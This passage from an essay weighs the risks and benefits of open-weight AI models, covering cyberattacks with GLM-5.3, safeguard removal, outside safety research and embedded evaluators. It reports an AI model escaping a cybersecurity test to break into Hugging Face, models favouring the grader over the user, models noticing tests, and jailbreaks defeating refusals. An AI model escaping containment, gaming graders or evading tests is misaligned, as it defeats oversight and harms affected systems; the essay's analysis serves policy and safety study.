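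Chip exports to China could change this far faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Since an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, three million of them would provide roughly 37 times the computing power Horinger has. A state that already hosts the leading companies could also become a rogue actor, and it would not face a chip shortage.

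Finally, the leader might pause while others carry on. Suppose the leader would take a year on average to find the last idea. An outsider with a thousandth of the computing power would take a thousand years on average, so if the leader paused for six months, the outsider would have only a 0.05% chance of finding the idea in that time. A rival with half the leader's computing power would have a 22% chance. The race that worried Bostrom is therefore mostly between a few well-equipped developers, and small groups with open models add little to it unless there are very many of them.

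### Are open weights the immediate problem?

danielms (2026) turned this reasoning into a political argument in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on 24 November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. At the start of the post, danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

danielms considers recursive self-improvement the biggest current problem with AI and wants governments to stop frontier development. In danielms's view, this doesn't require a ban on open weights, because today's open models aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough at a time to improve themselves. Smaller laboratories couldn't use them for this purpose anyway, since the research takes "tons of compute". The models inside the leading companies are far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening.

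Most of this agrees with the evidence above, but the claim about the gap is the weakest. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving, not how far behind everyone else is, and published comparisons of open and closed models show no clear trend. If Anthropic has doubled its speed and open models are still only a few months behind its public ones, open-model developers must have sped up too.

The best reply is that "immediate" may not mean very long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If open models were four to seven months behind, an open equivalent would appear between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. It might take longer, since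 the usual estimates of the lag compare open models with publicly available closed ones.

Once such a model is public, its developer can't stop people from using it for AI research. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that built-in safeguards offer little or no defence. Scott Alexander, who is less worried, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists with open models to undermine. If those companies do find one, he expects defenders to keep an advantage even after open models catch up.

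danielms's own remedy makes the reply stronger. If governments stopped frontier development, open models could catch up within months, and any company or state with a large data centre could then continue from there. danielms could answer that whoever enforces the halt can watch the large data centres too, since there are few of them and they are hard to hide. That works for as long as self-improvement needs a large data centre. Eth and Davidson warn that in a software-only explosion, rules based on computing power would quickly become outdated.

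## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open models?

A group too small to win a race to self-improving AI can still use an open model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital's security staff can download the same model to defend them. Running it doesn't require a giant data centre. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model at the centre of the dispute in late 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips.

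### What a developer gives up

When a developer repairs an ordinary program, most users want the new version, but someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it has no reason to accept a safer one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its larger open model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

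It is hard to tell how much harm open models do, because nobody monitors private copies the way a developer can monitor a hosted model.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can also switch off its filters and remove its refusals. People have published thousands of open text models altered to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, but the developer can respond when it notices.

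### When publication helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research prevents more misuse than it enables. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication gets many people to look for a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

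The table applies their questions to two examples.

| | Flaw in a web browser | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often, because many people search the same code | Perhaps not, if few laboratories know the method |
| Can outsiders help to find a solution? | Yes, any good programmer can | Only those with a suitable laboratory |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a small change to the code | A vaccine, if researchers can make one |
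| How quickly does it reach people? | Within days or weeks, by automatic update | Over months or years |

Open-source programmers have long argued that "many eyes" make software safer, because someone reading the code will notice each flaw. This works well when the person who notices a flaw can also fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it held for AI. The argument is weaker when AI is used to deceive people, because no software update can stop them from believing a convincing fake phone call.

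The speed of repair can decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model. Suppose 100 groups can exploit a flaw and defenders take 30 days to find and fix it. The attackers then have 3,000 group-days to use it. If releasing a model triples the number of groups but cuts the repair time to 7 days, the total falls to 2,100. But if the flaw is in an old hospital scanner that nobody updates, it stays open and the release only triples the number of attackers.

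### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at building *exploits*, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

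During the delay, selected security partners used the model while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, these included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai said the release would help defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. This challenged Anthropic, which had given its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Z.ai also acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the weights.

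In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far and put it about four months behind the best American models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*).

Anthropic published a more alarming report on 29 September. Its researchers asked GLM-5.3 to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. In a harder test on 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, never did.

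The researchers also paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert, who gave it less than an hour of attention over one day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic's main complaint was about safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote the report, got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they agreed that defenders could benefit too. Within days of the release, other developers had published versions of the model without the refusals.

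Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers, and its report supports its policy of restricting access. The comparison of safeguards deserves particular caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and had probably already defended its own models against the ones it knew. The simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would agree to help, not whether an attack would have worked.

Groups outside Anthropic found similar abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with many steps that depended on earlier ones. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed.

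In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it. It kept reproducing memorised code even when told not to. GLM-5.3 may therefore be worse at attacking a company's private software, which it has never seen, than its results on public code suggest.

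### When a fix tells attackers where to look

Open-source developers usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this quickly enough to matter. They gave the model up to 48 hours with the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped.

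For each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could take a file from any visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider, including Z.ai itself, blocked the work.

Firefox now ships updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before users receive it, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an exploit has five days left to use it. Openness then helps attackers, because the public fix shows them where the flaw is.

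But the experiment was harder than you would guess from the $1,000 figure. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release, which should make later attacks harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed.

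Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. This would shift the balance back towards defenders, but it would make software development somewhat less open. They make no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall.

### Few attacks, or few that anyone can see?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. The weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more attacks but no "step change in risk". He treated the warnings as a prediction that open models would soon cripple computer systems, and expected that prediction to be wrong.

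A quiet month is some evidence against an immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence about what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had nearly five months to prepare before late August. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations, had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Such a leak would have given attackers the model before defenders made most of the resulting repairs.

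Lambert also noted that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But companies that run closed models keep records of what their customers do, which makes those attacks easier to trace. Even if attackers used open and closed models equally often, the reports could link more attacks to closed ones. The reports do show that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse.

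Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". He wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

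A newly disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and disclosing it may have prevented one. On 29 October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, without major damage, but that this was "borrowed time". News of a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke the same day.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

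The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

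This is the clearest official statement that attackers are using open models, but it lists two sources of the attackers' AI without giving the share of attacks that involved each. The increase began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but better agent software, a growing trade in stolen accounts and a surge in newly disclosed security flaws could also explain the timing.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is about AI in general, so it doesn't show how much open weights contributed.

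An AI agent can be called open source even if the model it uses is closed. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it act, for instance by running code, and the label may refer only to that software. In August the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents to attack Taiwan's government, Axios reports. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around the model.

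The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance is also hard to blame on open weights. The FBI attributed it to North Korea, and Binance's investigators said the attackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

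### What defenders get from open models

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in at its model-sharing site by an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 instead.

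*when guardrails go wrong*, an essay in favour of open models, calls the episode a clear example of how they make defence easier. An investigator has to ask what malicious code does and how it works, but a criminal might ask the same questions, so a cautious closed model may refuse to help either. An open model also lets the investigator keep stolen passwords and customers' data on the company's own machines.

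Closed companies could solve part of this problem without releasing weights by giving verified defenders models that refuse less, and some already do. Foerster says researchers who study defence can sometimes get special access, but that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it. An investigator may also need help within hours and have no time to apply for access.

Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Glasswing has found even more flaws, so restricted access can also help defenders a great deal. Open weights mainly help people whom Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't select, or who couldn't afford the service.

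Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, sees large gains on both sides. In ChinaTalk's interview *cyber apocalypse now*, he says AI has so far favoured defenders, but he expects states to retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyberweapons worth billions of dollars. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that a weaker model that criminals can run privately may matter more than a stronger one they can't get. Criminal groups aren't usually held back by one difficult task, so they could gain by using agents for many ordinary ones. A person could supervise a team of agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread, without a company monitoring them.

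Restricting American developers wouldn't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks what the alternative to open release is if malicious actors can get comparable models elsewhere. This is a good objection to a rule that binds only one country, but a weaker objection to asking each developer to delay open release until defenders have had time to use its model.

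### Can developers leave the danger out?

Developers can try to keep a model from learning how to make a biological weapon by filtering dangerous documents out of its training data. If that works, removing the model's refusals wouldn't reveal the method.

Filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. The filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. They could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

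OpenAI, however, found one form of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't say how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters succeed and others fail. Filtering also seems to do little about narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Hacking is an even harder case, because a programmer needs to recognise a flaw to repair it. A filter that removed all knowledge of such flaws from GLM-5.3 would also make it useless to defenders. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence.

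Developers can also train a finished model so that later retraining has less effect on its safeguards. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined such methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In practice, developers aim to make removing the safeguards too expensive to be worthwhile, which may stop an amateur but is unlikely to stop a government.

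### How far could hacking take a rogue actor?

Hackers can do enormous damage without coming close to a decisive strategic advantage. An open model alone is a poor way to get one, because everybody can download it and the best-equipped defenders have stronger closed models. A gang that used GLM-5.3 to rob a thousand companies still couldn't build the next model before OpenAI.

A rogue actor might still steal what it can't build. Mowshowitz reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. A hostile group with the same access could look for research ideas that Anthropic hasn't published. Stolen money could also help. The sum taken from Binance is close to the estimated $6.4 billion cost of Huawei's Horinger data centre, though a thief under sanctions would struggle to turn it into AI chips. Open models could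 therefore help a rogue actor join the race even if the models are too weak to improve themselves.

The attacks seen so far are much weaker evidence about whether Bostrom is right to fear technologies that make attack far easier than defence. Good security practice may stop nearly all of today's AI-assisted break-ins and still be no help against an engineered virus. The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If open models created a 1% chance of a catastrophic biological attack each year, there would be a 97% chance of no such attack in three years.

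## Does outside access make AI safer?

Outsiders who can download a model or read about how it works may use that access to make AI safer, but may also use it to make AI more capable. Openness leaves the world better prepared only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of safety work and 1,000 units of other work to build an advanced AI safely. If it does 10 units of safety work and 100 of other work a year, it will finish both in ten years. If it opens its research and outsiders add 5 units of safety work and 20 of other work a year, the safety work is finished after 6.7 years, 20 months before the rest. If outsiders instead add 5 units of safety work and 80 of other work a year, the AI is ready about 13 months before the safety work is finished. Outsiders can spend most of their effort on other work and still help, as long as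 they spend a larger share of it on safety than the laboratory does.

Bostrom gave two reasons why outside access might make AI safer. One is that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. A company that overrates its model's programming ability finds out when the programs crash, but nothing may correct its mistaken belief that the model would never deceive anyone. Outsiders are less likely to share the company's optimism. He thought this might resemble the debate over making flu viruses more transmissible to study them, in which epidemiologists were questioning the work of flu researchers.

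His other reason is that safety is a public good. A company collects the revenue from a more capable product but only a small part of the benefit of a safer one, so university researchers and charities may care relatively more about safety.

Bostrom also saw reasons to doubt that outside access makes AI safer. Outsiders may prefer capability work because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. For example, academics did much of the work on the efficient design that Moonshot and Alibaba later adapted for their newest models. Bostrom added that more openness would help safety work less, since it is already fairly open, and that safety work may be harder to divide among many scattered people.

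Less careful outsiders might dilute an unusually conscientious laboratory's focus on safety. But Bostrom warned that most groups will consider themselves unusually conscientious, which makes this argument a convenient excuse for secrecy.

### What researchers have found inside open models

Some of the clearest examples of useful outside research concern *emergent misalignment*. If someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, the model may also behave badly on unrelated subjects. A developer could cause this by accident, so knowing why it happens is important.

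*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on three sets of harmful examples. The models then misbehaved at rates between 17% and 35%. To see what had changed inside them, the study used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each tending to respond to one kind of content.

Only 7% to 27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. In all four models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and being an assistant became less active.

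An outsider could have done the first half of this experiment through a developer's fine-tuning service, if the developer accepted the harmful examples. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of how fine-tuning undermines safeguards used such services. But an ordinary service returns only the model's answers, so the outsider couldn't have found out which features had changed.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines the same two kinds of evidence. The researchers asked models to answer questionnaires while playing different characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the models chose extreme ratings more often, and the same character's answers varied more from one attempt to the next. The researchers could have discovered this with only a fine-tuning service.

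The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They found that after harmful training, the model's internal representations of the characters varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or in a copy with harmless fine-tuning. They concluded that harmful training can weaken a model's ability to tell characters apart. Without the weights, they would have seen the odd answers but not this evidence about the cause.

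Such evidence is valuable because researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses several explanations. Harmful training may strengthen a bad character that the model had already learned to imitate. Its effects may instead spill over from one feature to others stored nearby. Or the model may have become more obedient and begun to see hostile intent in people's requests. These explanations suggest different remedies, but they all predict bad answers, so the answers alone are weak evidence for choosing between them. The spillover explanation is still an intuition because its proponents haven't measured the training adjustments that would confirm it. Measuring them requires access to the model's weights during training.

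Outsiders don't always need a model's weights. They needed only the ordinary service to discover that GPT-4o flattered its users excessively. Sometimes research requires more than weights. *Deep Ignorance* studied what happens when a model never reads about biological threats, which required controlling the training data from the start.

### How much research uses open models?

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds at least one open-weight language model in 53.6% of studies from the era of large language models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that 44% of 2026 papers that used a single family of models chose an open-weight one. Both figures cover research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower, though studies of a model's internal workings must depend on open weights more than most.

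Open weights also let researchers repeat old experiments, because a downloaded model stays available. Of the papers that used a closed model from a major provider, 34% relied on at least one that the provider had shut down by June 2026. Nobody outside those companies can now check the results that depended on those models.

### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

The best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, but researchers often study much smaller models. The open models in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* averaged 24.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Small models are cheaper to run and retrain, so releasing a huge model doesn't mean many academics can afford to study it.

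Some results will probably carry over to frontier models. The same kinds of features changed in all four models in the first experiment above, which suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the researchers deliberately caused the bad behaviour with harmful examples, and a frontier model that became misaligned during ordinary training might differ internally.

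Finding a fault in a weak model is more informative than failing to find one. If an open model deceives its users, developers of stronger models have good reason to look for the same problem, but a model that doesn't may just be bad at deception. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. A test that works on a weak model may therefore give false reassurance about a stronger one, which could notice the test and behave differently.

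The best reply is that outsiders can develop methods as well as test particular models. If academics use a small open model to develop a better way to detect deception, Anthropic's staff can try it on a model that Anthropic would never release. Open release of small models can therefore help make the strongest models safer without anyone publishing the strongest models' weights. This depends on the company using the method and being honest about the result.

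### Letting evaluators in without publishing

A developer can also give a few outsiders deep access to its strongest models and keep everyone else out. Bostrom recommended that outsiders help with safety research where this would not require the developer to disclose too much sensitive information.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the evidence privately and publish their conclusions.

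Outsiders who have access during development can catch dangers that they couldn't catch in time from a public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks. For example, a misaligned model that only employees are using might sabotage its successor. Apollo cites the experimental OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose well before outsiders would normally test a model. Publishing the final weights would also have come too late.

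OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors in November, including METR. The table shows the terms of two of these pilots alongside those of METR's pilot at Anthropic. The terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

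| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past records |
| Publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo can explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

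Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will study at least one internal-only model, but its report will give the public no specifics about that model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

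Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, sets a higher standard than a short pilot by recommending continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for evaluators to raise urgent concerns.

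Redactions can greatly affect what the public learns. METR studied internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

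*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some such employees.

These ties weaken Bostrom's first reason for wanting outsiders, that they wouldn't share the insiders' biases. Thousands of outsiders studying an open model are more independent, but they see much less than embedded evaluators do. Those evaluators also need a company's permission to enter, whereas critics who have downloaded a model can keep studying it without permission.

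### Publishing how capable a model is

Companies can also be open about how capable their models are without revealing how they built them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *perplexity* of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the *loss*, which is about 2.1 in this example.

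Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), noted that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data" and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan doubted that perplexity alone was a good basis for a limit. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

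Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own figures, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder because they divide text differently. Suppose one model treats "sunflower" as a single token with a probability of 1 in 16, while another splits it into "sun" and "flower" and gives each part a probability of 1 in 4. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first model's perplexity on it is 16 and the second's is 4.

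Even imperfect figures on how fast AI is improving could help companies coordinate. A company that slows down has little way of knowing whether its rivals have slowed too, and a shared measure would help each of them check. The figures would also help governments and the public prepare. Bostrom observed that this benefit doesn't require anyone to publish technical details.

The same figures could increase rivalry between companies. In some models of the AI race, companies that discover they are close together cut corners on safety. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model that was better than GPT-6.2. A competitor who sees this learns that another large improvement is possible and may spend more trying to find it.

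A neutral body could reduce this problem. In an endnote, Bostrom suggested that a trusted third party might monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate at critical moments. METR now has staff at, or agreements with, both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed to a limit and showed METR the relevant figures, METR could confirm their compliance without telling either company how far ahead the other was.

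### When safety research makes AI more capable

Bostrom favoured publishing safety techniques, but some of them also make AI more useful. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly put satisfying the grader of their work ahead of doing what the user asked. Publishing a fix would make AI safer, but it would also give every developer a better product.

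In the example at the start, a laboratory needed ten years for its safety work and ten for everything else. If a published technique saves one year of safety work and two years of other work, the AI will be ready a year before the safety work is done. If it saves two years of safety work and one year of other work, the safety work will be done a year before the AI is ready. Researchers therefore have reason to withhold a technique when they expect it to speed up capability more than safety and when others are unlikely to discover it soon.

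One important exception is a technique that stops safety measures from slowing an AI down but doesn't improve an unsafe AI. It would count as a capability advance, but publishing it would give careless developers less reason to skip safety measures.

Withholding a safety technique also does more harm if somebody else may finish first. A developer certain to win needs the technique only for its own model, but one that might lose should want its rivals to have it, because safety depends on the winner's precautions. The developer could share it privately with the few companies that might win, though they may use it to catch up.

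A company's commercial interests nearly always favour withholding information, and outsiders can't judge its reasons without seeing what it withheld. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic declined because publishing the redacted material could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he replied that this was no reason to keep the report from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
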